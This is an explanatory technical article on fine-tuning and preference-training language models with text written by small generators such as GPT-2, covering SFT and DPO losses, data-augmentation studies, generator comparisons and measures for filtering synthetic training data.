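# Training on text from small language models: how its quality affects supervised fine-tuning and later preference training

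## The two training stages and what counts as low-quality text

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers build an assistant by training such a model first on a very large body of ordinary writing, then on a smaller set of example answers, and finally on judgements that one answer is better than another. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) describes this order as standard.

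Another language model can write the example answers instead of people. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, found that methods for making such synthetic text often secure its quality simply by sampling from a large, state-of-the-art model. A small, weak model can also write the answers, but then much of the text is poor. The result depends on how much the trained model learns from the poor text and on what later preference training can repair or use. Few experiments test this whole sequence directly, so most of the evidence comes from similar set-ups. In all of them, the generator is the model that writes the training text, and the student is the model that trains on it.

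### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a text $x$ with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ as a product of such predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

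A model that predicts the next word well on web pages picks up grammar, facts and some skill at the tasks the pages demonstrate. Doing what a user asks is a separate task. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, called it "very different" from next-word prediction in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) partly attributes the untruthful and toxic outputs of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, to the next-word objective.

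Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the missing behaviour by example. Developers collect prompts with answers and train the student to reproduce the answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write the loss, which is the number that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

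Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its answer in the training set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training set.

The loss has no term for how good $y$ is. Suppose a training example asks for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" as the answer. If training raises the student's probability for that answer from 1% to 10%, the example's contribution to the loss falls from about 4.6 to about 2.3, just as it would if the answer were "Canberra". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) object that training on human-written summaries does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the low-quality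 ones.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the training examples, the low-quality share, comes from a weak generator, and nothing in the prompts indicates which examples those are. The loss is then $(1-p)$ times the average loss on the good examples plus $p$ times the average loss on the weak ones. A student with unlimited data and capacity minimises this sum by matching the mixture, so a fraction $p$ of its own answers resemble the weak generator's. For real students, that fraction can be higher or lower than $p$. They have finite data, what they learn from one prompt affects their answers to others, and developers often sample from them in a way that favours the likeliest tokens, which can suppress a minority style. Still, nothing in SFT itself steers the student towards the better part of its data.

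### Preference training

Preference training adds information about which answers are better or worse, and it usually follows supervised fine-tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations from human labelers and then collected rankings of model outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that people can often compare two answers more easily than an expert can write a good one. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

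The older way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trains a reward model to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers one answer to another with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The student then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

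A penalty keeps the student close to the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The penalty is β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. Without the penalty, the student could start producing text that the reward model can't score reliably, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with no separate reward model. One reason to want this, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a bad one can greatly affect the result. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward in the penalised problem equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, the best student's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The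 two answers in a pair share their prompt, so that term disappears when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss on the student itself. It is easiest to read with a short name, $\rho_\theta$, for the same ratio taken with the student in training:

$$\rho_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

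$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $\pi_\theta$ the student, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\sigma$ the same function as before. The ratio $\rho_\theta$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the student than under the reference. A smaller β lets the student move further from the reference, because lowering the loss by the same amount takes a larger change in probabilities.

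When the student starts as a copy of the reference, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. Halving the probability of the chosen answer and cutting that of the rejected one to an eighth has the same effect, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. DPO can therefore improve the student's ranking of the two answers without making the chosen one more likely. Each training step still pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the student currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

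In practice, DPO differs from RLHF in which text the student learns from. RLHF keeps sampling from the student during training, so the reward model scores the student's current answers. Text sampled from the model being trained is called on-policy. DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs and samples nothing new. In the standard recipe, the reference model writes both answers in each pair before training starts, but developers often reuse public preference sets with answers written by other models. When the fine-tuned model that wrote the answers was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a model to the chosen answers and used it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch with the original model.

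Weak text can therefore affect preference training in two ways. It may be in the preference pairs, or it may have shaped the fine-tuned model, which is both the student's starting point and the reference that β keeps the student close to. In the second case, weak text has an influence even if every pair is excellent.

### GPT-2 as the standard weak generator

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes. The paper by Radford and colleagues lists them as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI later gave 124 million for the smallest and 1,558 million for the largest, which is why the range is often described as "124 million to 1.5 billion". The training text, WebText, came from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three "karma" points from other users. After cleaning, it held slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 was only pretrained;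 it had no instruction fine-tuning or preference training.

As a result, GPT-2 continues documents, and it performs a task mainly when the output would naturally come next in one. To get summaries, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article. When they removed it, the average score for word overlap with the reference summaries fell by 6.4 points.

Given the invented prompt "Explain in one sentence why bread rises," GPT-2 might continue with "Explain in one paragraph why the crust turns brown. List the ingredients you used." On the web, a line like this prompt tends to appear in a worksheet, followed by another question. A current instruction-trained model would answer with something like "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which the dough traps as bubbles."

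Real outputs show the same pattern. On a page where OpenAI compares its models, GPT-5 responded to a prompt for a 50-word story about a toaster that becomes sentient by writing the story, while GPT-2 produced another writing assignment, for a 100-word story about sustainability. GPT-2 came closer when asked what it would say to a future OpenAI model. It produced a fluent first-person paragraph that begins near the question but shifts to the goals of someone doing AI research. OpenAI picked these single samples for display, so they illustrate the failure but don't measure how often it occurs.

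### Four things called quality

The toaster assignment contains no false statements and its English is passable, but it is useless as an answer. Calling it "low-quality" doesn't explain why, because "quality" can refer to at least four properties, and a text can lack one of them and still have the others.

Correctness is whether the content is true or the solution is right. GPT-2 is very weak here. Its largest version correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of factual queries. Radford and colleagues counted only exact matches, which can miss correct answers that are worded differently. Systems that could look things up in documents scored between 30 and 50%. One GPT-2 answer names California as the largest US state by land mass, which is well formed and the right kind of answer to the question, but wrong.

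GPT-2 does far better on fluency, which is whether text reads as natural, connected language. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and OpenAI reports a score of 6.91 out of 10 for the largest model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. Credibility is a looser notion than fluency, but these scores still contrast sharply with the 4.1% figure. Much of GPT-2's output sounds better than it is, so a quick reader can easily miss its errors.

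Fit to the task is whether the text does what the prompt asked. The toaster assignment fails only on this criterion. GPT-2's limerick about a dog, on another OpenAI comparison page, has the required five lines but not the rhymes, and its line "Then I bit and it turned Sunday" is not very fluent either.

Diversity is a property of a set of texts rather than of individual answers. A thousand copies of one answer would make a poor training set, even if that answer were correct, fluent and relevant.

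Havrilla and colleagues use "quality" to cover both correctness and fit to the task. They represent the target task as a probability distribution over prompts and answers, and call a dataset low-quality if many of its samples fall far outside that distribution. They treat diversity and complexity (roughly, how difficult the examples are) separately. In their survey, quality in this sense mattered most for performance on prompts like those in training, while diversity mattered most for performance on unfamiliar ones. Combining correctness and fit is reasonable for code, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. It works less well for GPT-2 text, because a false but relevant answer may teach the student model a different habit from a harmless but irrelevant one. The human ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected are closer to the division used here, with separate scores for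 accuracy (whether the summary's statements are in the source), coherence (whether the summary is easy to read on its own) and coverage (whether it includes the important information).

### Quality relative to the student

Each of these properties can also be judged in absolute or relative terms. Absolute quality is measured on the same scale for every student, such as the share of answers that are right. Relative quality compares the text with what the student would have written without it.

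On Natural Questions, the largest GPT-2 model answered 4.1% of questions correctly, while the smallest did not exceed 1.0%, the score of a baseline that always returns the most common answer for the type of question. The largest model's answers are poor in absolute terms, but they are better than the smallest model's own. If the student were a current assistant, they would be much worse than the answers it already produces.

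Whether human text ranks above model text also depends on the model. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from several models with the reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to the references 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries from a model ten times as large, but with only SFT, to the references 43% of the time.

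For SFT, it is often more informative to judge the training text's quality relative to the student's own output. Training moves the student towards the text whether that text is better or worse than what the student already writes, so the student's starting point determines whether it improves. The comparison can also differ by property. Havrilla and colleagues report signs of a trade-off between the quality and variety of a model's output, so text from a weak generator could conceivably be less correct than a strong student's output but more diverse.

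Preference pairs also have a quality gap, which is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer. This gap is independent of the answers' absolute quality. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a pair of bad answers can have the same gap, and receive the same label, as a pair of excellent ones.

### Small generators and small students

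Many papers that mention GPT-2 use it only as the model being trained. It takes little compute to train, and its training text comes from people or stronger models. These papers show how a small model learns, but not what happens when a model of any size is trained on text that GPT-2 wrote. A literature search for "GPT-2" and "fine-tuning" will mostly find papers of this kind.

OpenAI's notes on the release of the largest GPT-2 describe the model as both a student and a generator. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies used it as a student, fine-tuning it on writing from four extremist positions, and showed that the fine-tuned models could generate synthetic propaganda. OpenAI used GPT-2 as a generator and trained a classifier to distinguish its outputs from WebText. The classifier detected about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2. Training on the outputs of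 larger models made detection more accurate and robust, so the size of the generator affected the student, which in this case was the classifier. This finding does not carry over to SFT, because an SFT student learns to produce the generator's text rather than recognise it.

Preference training adds more roles, because one model may write the fine-tuning text, another the chosen answers and a third the rejected ones. "DPO with GPT-2" can mean training GPT-2 on pairs written by a stronger model, or training a stronger model on pairs in which GPT-2 wrote the rejected answers.

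## Generating fine-tuning text with a GPT-2-sized model

GPT-2 continues documents, so to get training examples from it, a developer has to make such an example the likely continuation. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups found ways to do this, mostly for tasks with few human-written examples. They followed similar steps: fine-tune or prompt the generator, choose a sampling method, generate text, label each text, and train a student model on the result. The students generally improved, but nearly all of them were not trained to imitate GPT-2's writing, so the results are limited evidence about SFT on GPT-2's answers.

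### Fine-tuning or prompting the generator

Seed examples are the real examples that start the process. *Do Not Have Enough Data?* (Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues, 2019) studied text classification, in which the student assigns each sentence to one of a fixed set of classes, and used as few as five seed examples per class. One of its datasets, ATIS, consists of requests to an airline information system, with classes such as flight time, aircraft and city.

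The researchers joined the seeds into one text. Each seed began with its class name, followed by a separator, the sentence and an end marker. They then trained GPT-2 on this text with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Given the class name "Aircraft" and the separator, the fine-tuned model could continue with "show me all the types of aircraft used flying from atl to dallas". They named the method LAMBADA.

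Fine-tuning on a handful of sentences teaches GPT-2 the format, the topic and when to stop. Most of the content still comes from pretraining, as Yang, Malaviya and colleagues (2020) showed in *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*. They used the medium and large versions of GPT-2 to write multiple-choice questions that call for everyday knowledge, with separate copies writing the questions, the correct answers and the wrong answers. One of their benchmarks was WinoGrande, where the student decides which of two names or things fits a blank in a sentence. Questions from the pretrained GPT-2 raised the student's validation score by 3.9 points, while questions from the same generator trained without pretraining raised it by only 0.2 points.

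Prompting does not change the generator's parameters. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) prompts pretrained models such as GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, to write whole datasets with no human-labelled examples. DINO, the method in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models* (2021), prompts GPT2-XL to write pairs of sentences with a chosen degree of similarity. Prompting takes less compute than fine-tuning and works without labelled data. However, it relies on GPT-2 to continue sensibly from a description of the task, and GPT-2 failed to do this with the toaster prompt.

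*A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) describes a method that fine-tunes GPT-2 on the examples of each class, then starts each new text with a random word from the originals so that the outputs begin differently. Fine-tuning much larger generators is expensive, so developers tend to put a few seed examples in the prompt instead.

The choice of seeds also affects the generated text. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that seeds on which the student had a high loss led, on average, to new questions on which it also had a high loss. The main generator was GPT-4o, which is far stronger than GPT-2 and received its seeds in a prompt. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on five sentences per class probably depends on its seeds at least as much, because it has little other information about the task.

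### Choosing the sampling settings

At every step, a language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$. Temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the choice of token favours the high scores:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. These become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the text more predictable and usually more fluent, but the outputs resemble each other more, while raising it adds both variety and mistakes.

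Greedy decoding is the extreme case, where the model always picks the most likely token. The same prompt then always produces the same text, and long passages from GPT-2 tend to become repetitive. Nucleus sampling is a compromise that samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. In the example above, it would drop the third token. This removes the long tail of unlikely tokens, which cause many of a weak model's worst mistakes, but leaves several options at most steps.

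The best decoding setting depends on what the text is for. Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling for questions, greedy decoding for short answers, and nucleus sampling at a low temperature (0.5 on two of the benchmarks) for longer answers. For distractors, they left the temperature at its normal value to get more variety. A generator's errors do less harm in distractors, which are supposed to be wrong. Exact duplicates made up only 0.06% of the generated questions for CommonsenseQA, another of the benchmarks.

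How freely to sample also depends on how much text the developer plans to discard. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues generated ten times as many sentences as they needed and kept those that a classifier trained on the seeds assigned to the intended class with the most confidence. A developer who discards nine sentences in ten can accept more bad ones, and so can sample more freely. However, such a filter tends to keep sentences that resemble the seeds, which removes some of the variety that a higher temperature provides.

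### Attaching labels

In LAMBADA, GPT-2 writes each sentence to fit a given class name, but the sentence may not fit. DINO tries to improve the match during sampling. When GPT2-XL writes a pair of sentences that should differ in meaning, DINO steers it away from continuations that would suit a higher similarity label.

Another option is to ignore the generator's label and let a model trained on the human examples assign a new one. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on validation sets. On a version of WinoGrande with about 10,000 human-written training questions, the student scored 75.9% without synthetic data, 76.2% with GPT-2's labels and 77.7% with the new ones. On CommonsenseQA, the student scored higher with GPT-2's labels (78.1%) than with the new ones (77.7%) or without synthetic data (77.1%).

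Anaby-Tavor and colleagues also got better results with the generator's labels. When they replaced these with a classifier's labels, the accuracy of their best student on the airline requests fell from 75.7% to 73.2%, and a weaker student lost more than nine points. The reason may be that a classifier trained on five examples per class is unreliable. The amount of human data can't explain the difference between WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA, since Yang and colleagues had roughly the same amount for both.

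Yang and colleagues also tested how much the labels matter by keeping GPT-2's WinoGrande questions but assigning the labels at random. The student's score fell to 66.8%, about nine points below its score with no synthetic data. On CommonsenseQA, random labels only cancelled the benefit of the synthetic data. The students were therefore learning from the pairing of text and label, and more text about the task was not enough by itself.

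### What the students gained

The students were mostly BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained models that developers typically use to classify or score text rather than write it. The table gives test scores without and with GPT-2's examples. In the first three rows, the student had five human-written examples per class. Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the synthetic questions and then on the human-written ones.

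| Study | Task | Student | Without GPT-2 text | With GPT-2 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaby-Tavor and colleagues | Airline requests (ATIS), 17 classes | BERT | 53.3 | 75.7 |
| Anaby-Tavor and colleagues | Factual questions by type (TREC), 50 classes | BERT | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Anaby-Tavor and colleagues | Telecoms customer support, 87 classes | BERT | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | WinoGrande | RoBERTa-large | 67.5 | 71.4 |
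| Yang and colleagues | CommonsenseQA | RoBERTa-large | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | RoBERTa-large | 39.4 | 48.2 |

The gain on the airline requests is an outlier. (The paper reports a relative improvement of 58.5%, but its two accuracies give 42%.) Most of the original requests belong to a single class, and Anaby-Tavor and colleagues attribute the large gain partly to GPT-2's ability to supply sentences for the rare classes. They also hid the labels of real airline requests and had a classifier relabel them. BERT reached only 54.5% when trained on these requests, compared with 75.7% on GPT-2's sentences. The real requests were as unbalanced as the original dataset, which would help to explain the gap, and their labels came from a weak classifier. For a small recurrent network, however, the real sentences worked better than GPT-2's (40.1%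 against 33.7%).

GPT-2's text helped most where human examples were scarce. With 100 real examples per class, two of the three students that Anaby-Tavor and colleagues tested on the airline requests no longer benefited. On the two smallest versions of WinoGrande, with 160 and 640 questions, Yang and colleagues found that adding synthetic questions helped about as much as having four times as many human ones. Even quite poor text can help. Many of the science questions GPT-2 wrote for them were flawed, because science questions need precise wording, yet this benchmark had the largest gain of the three in the table.

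DINO trained its student without human labels. The student, a version of RoBERTa that measures how similar two sentences are, still did better on four of six test sets than models trained on human-labelled sentence pairs from a related task.

*ZeroGen* omits both the human labels and the filter. According to *UniGen* (2024), this kind of generation produces mislabelled and irrelevant examples. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) reports that the student's performance drops quickly after several passes through the data because the student starts to fit the bad examples. The paper proposes giving those examples less weight.

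### GPT-2 against LLaMA-2 in grammar correction

If weak text can be this useful, a much stronger generator might add little. One direct comparison, in *Improving Grammatical Error Correction via Contextual Data Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), seems to support this. The paper compared the smallest GPT-2 with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an instruction-trained model more than fifty times its size.

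The student, a 400-million-parameter BART model, reads a sentence and writes a corrected version. To make its training pairs, the researchers first collected real errors and their corrections from sentences that people had corrected. One such error is a missing "from" in "move from one place to another". The generator then wrote a new, correct sentence around the corrected phrase. The researchers used a simple rule to put the original error back into half of the sentences, which gave pairs of faulty and correct text. Some of these pairs were wrong, so the researchers used a correction model they had already trained to write new corrections for the faulty sentences.

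Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on correct sentences with gaps in them, but prompted LLaMA-2 with five examples instead. Each model generated 200,000 training examples for the last of the student's three training stages. They scored the student with F0.5, which combines the share of its edits that are right with the share of errors it fixes, and gives more weight to the first. On the development set, the student scored 61.05 with GPT-2's examples and 61.08 with LLaMA-2's. They concluded that the choice of generator made little difference, and used GPT-2 for most of their other experiments because it was faster. They also found that LLaMA-2 wrote more fluent and varied sentences but followed the instructions less reliably.

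However, the student scored 61.06 with no added examples, and neither generator's text improved on that at this stage. Two useless sets would also have scored about the same, so the near-tie doesn't show that GPT-2's text is as good as LLaMA-2's. The full method, which also adds 2 million synthetic pairs one stage earlier, did help, reaching 61.53 on the development set. Wang and colleagues found that the added text helped more at that earlier stage, where the human-corrected data is of lower quality, but they did not report the comparison with LLaMA-2 there.

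The final relabelling also narrows the difference between the generators. On one test set, the full method raised the student's score from 68.6 to 69.8, but without the relabelling it lowered the score to 67.1. The corrections the student learned to produce therefore depended a good deal on the correction model, whichever generator had written the sentences.

### Why the text did not have to be a good answer

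The SFT loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, trains the student to produce $y$ from $x$, but not to produce $x$ itself. In LAMBADA, the sentence GPT-2 generates is $x$ and the class name is $y$. The student can still learn the correct class from a clumsy or unrealistic request about flights to Dallas, as long as the request is labelled correctly.

The results of Yang and colleagues fit this account, since bad labels hurt the student much more than bad questions did. Human raters judged 26% of GPT-2's CommonsenseQA questions to be nonsensical, ambiguous or unanswerable, such as "What country does a cow go to make a milk run?" The student still improved on that benchmark. On WinoGrande, keeping the synthetic questions but randomizing their labels left the student much worse off than using no synthetic data.

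GPT-2 was also noticeably better at writing questions than answer choices. Yang and colleagues asked people to answer the 1,027 questions that the raters had found acceptable, and to edit the choices whenever they could not pick a single correct one. People had to edit the choices for 55.3% of the questions. Some of these failures may come from a distractor that was also correct, rather than from a wrong answer. Training on the human-checked questions brought the student to 78.1% on the validation set, about the same as training on roughly fifty times as many unchecked questions.

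In SFT for an assistant, GPT-2's text would take the place of $y$. Every token of the answer would then become a target, including those in false claims and in passages that drift from the prompt. Longer answers make this worse because GPT-2 conditions each token on what it has already written, so an early mistake affects everything after it. As a rough illustration, if every token has a 1% chance of sending the text off course, a ten-token answer stays on course about 90% of the time, but a 200-token answer does so only about 13% of the time. The text is also harder to check, since a classifier can test whether a sentence belongs to one of 17 classes, but there is no equally simple test for advice on a cover letter.

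In grammar correction, the student learns to write whole sentences, but most of each target sentence is copied from the input, and only its grammar has to be right. "They are coming from the city center" is a good target even if it is false. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with LM-based Text Augmentation* (2021) comes closer to open-ended writing. It uses sentences from a fine-tuned GPT-2 to help train a system that puts structured data into words. In one part of the training, the system extracts data from a sentence and then rebuilds the sentence from that data. GPT-2's sentence is the target here, but the data, unlike a user's question, contains the facts needed to write the target, so the system can learn to express data faithfully even when the facts are invented.

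A theoretical result describes the same difficulty in more general terms. Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, derive an upper limit on the gap between a student's average loss on the real task and its loss on the synthetic training set:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; C\,\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_M)+D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal{D}_M,\mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}})\big]+\varepsilon$$

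Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of text that the real task requires, $\mathcal{D}_M$ is the distribution of the generator's output, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of the training text after prompting and selection. $C$ is the largest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from having a limited number of synthetic examples. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

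For short airline requests, a fine-tuned GPT-2 can come fairly close to the real distribution, so the first distance is small. For good answers to arbitrary questions, that distance is probably near 1. The limit is then about $C$ or higher, and the loss can never exceed $C$ anyway, so the result can't be used to judge whether GPT-2's answers make good or bad training text. Discarding GPT-2's worst answers can bring the training text closer to the task, but the formula doesn't reflect this improvement, because discarding answers increases the second distance and leaves the first unchanged.

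### What larger generators show about instruction answers

For open-ended answers, the closest evidence comes from generators much larger than GPT-2. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) collected answers from more than 50 open models to the same real user prompts. They then ran SFT on data from six of these models, each time training the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on 250,000 conversations from a single one.

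The table lists the generators by size and gives the student's scores on three of the nine benchmarks. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judges the student's answer to be better than a reference answer, with a correction for length. IFEval measures how often the student follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Generator | Parameters (billions) | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
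|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 7 | 17.3 | 29 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 21.1 | 38 | 33 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 52 | 25.1 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 24.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72 | 41.0 | 37 | 30 |
| Command R+ | 104 | 13.4 | 28 | 32 |

With the same prompts, student and number of examples, AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13.4 to 41.0 depending on the generator. Feuer and Hegde concluded that a generator's parameter count is an imperfect guide to the quality of its data. On AlpacaEval, that conclusion depends heavily on Command R+, the largest generator, whose data produced the lowest score. The rank correlation between size and score is about 0.1 across all six generators but 0.9 without Command R+. The IFEval results support the conclusion better, since the best student was trained on data from an 8-billion-parameter generator and the worst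 on data from a 52-billion-parameter one.

The generator mattered much less for knowledge, with MMLU-Pro scores staying between 29 and 33. Feuer and Hegde also checked whether students inherited their generators' relative strengths on particular benchmarks. Of the two generators they compared, the one that did better on a benchmark had the better student only half the time, as expected by chance.

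Style, however, carried over closely. Feuer and Hegde counted headings, lists, bold text and similar features in the answers of the same two generators and their students. On average, each student used these features at a rate within about 10% of its generator's, while one student used them about 2.6 times as often as the other. Feuer and Hegde concluded from these counts and the judge's comments that students readily learn to match the generator's answers in completeness, clarity and responsiveness, but learn skills such as mathematics only when the data is selected for that purpose.

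GPT-2 is poorly suited to generating answers to instructions because completeness and responsiveness to the prompt are among its weakest points, and they are also the qualities a student model copies most easily.

When Feuer and Hegde drew half of the answers from one model and half from another, the student's average score was either between those of students trained on each model alone or level with the lower one, so variety itself did not help. They also found that students learned better from models of their own family. A pretrained Qwen2-7B averaged 0.43 across the nine benchmarks after training on answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and 0.39 after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a Llama student, the difference was only 0.01. If similarity does help, GPT-2 is at a disadvantage as a generator for any current student.

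All six generators had instruction training, and the smallest has more than four times as many parameters as GPT2-XL. The finding that size is a poor guide therefore can't be extended to a model that often fails to answer the user's question. None of the experiments described here had a GPT-2-sized model write open-ended answers for an assistant to reproduce.

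## Measuring and filtering generated text before training

A model of GPT-2's size uses little compute to generate text, so a developer can produce far more than the student needs and discard most of it. This only works if the developer can identify the good text. Nobody can read several hundred thousand answers, so developers use automatic measures, each of which tracks only some of the four kinds of quality.

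### What the common measures catch and miss

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, define it for an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss on the answer, averaged over its tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 20. Garbled sentences and broken formatting have high perplexity, so a cut-off removes them. But false statements in ordinary words have low perplexity, and so does repetitive text from greedy decoding, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared a few times. A correct but unusual answer can have higher perplexity than either.

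A reward model can catch failures of fit, such as the toaster assignment. However, its training depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Nothing makes a score of 3 on a cooking question equivalent to a score of 3 on a mathematics question, so a single cut-off for a whole dataset can discard good answers to some prompts and keep bad answers to others. (Filtering preference pairs avoids this problem, because both answers share a prompt.)

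A developer can also ask a strong language model to rate each answer against written criteria. Such a judge can assess correctness, fluency and fit at once, but it misses errors that it would make itself, and its ratings can differ from people's. In *AutoSynth* (Bi, Song and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote the criteria and scored sample texts, while another model repeatedly revised the procedure that generated them. The tasks were explaining mathematical concepts and planning lessons. Expert-designed procedures won 96 to 99% of human comparisons, compared with 40 to 51% for models trained on the automatically designed data, yet those models beat the expert procedures on some of the metrics. Bi and colleagues suggest that the metrics capture qualities that human evaluators miss, but they may equally favor qualities that people don't value.

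For some prompts, the developer has the correct answer or a test that only a correct answer should pass. A program can compare the final number with the correct answer, or run the generated code against the test. This is the most direct check on correctness, and fluent writing can't influence it. But it accepts a right answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out, and most open-ended prompts have no answer key.

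An automatic check also covers only what it is programmed to check. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), models continued chess openings, and a filter accepted any continuation in valid notation without testing whether the moves were legal. The researchers' preliminary checks suggested that fully legal continuations were rare.

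Self-BLEU measures diversity by how many short word sequences each text shares with the others, so a lower value means more variety. It detects duplicates and stock phrases, but random words would also score very well. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* reports a Self-BLEU of 0.15 for film reviews written by GPT2-XL and 0.30 for human reviews, so GPT2-XL's reviews are more varied by this measure. But a RoBERTa classifier agreed with the labels on only 76% of GPT2-XL's reviews, compared with 96% of the human ones.

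### GPT-2 as a filter for larger students

Perplexity says little about whether an answer suits its prompt. To isolate the prompt's effect, Li and colleagues calculate the perplexity of the answer with and without the prompt, and divide one by the other. The result is the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score:

$$\text{IFD}(y\mid x)=\frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

If an answer has a perplexity of 40 alone and 30 after the prompt, its score is 0.75. A low score means the prompt already makes the answer easy to predict, so the student has less to learn from the pair. A score above 1 means the prompt makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests a mismatch between the two. Li and colleagues keep the pairs with the highest scores below 1.

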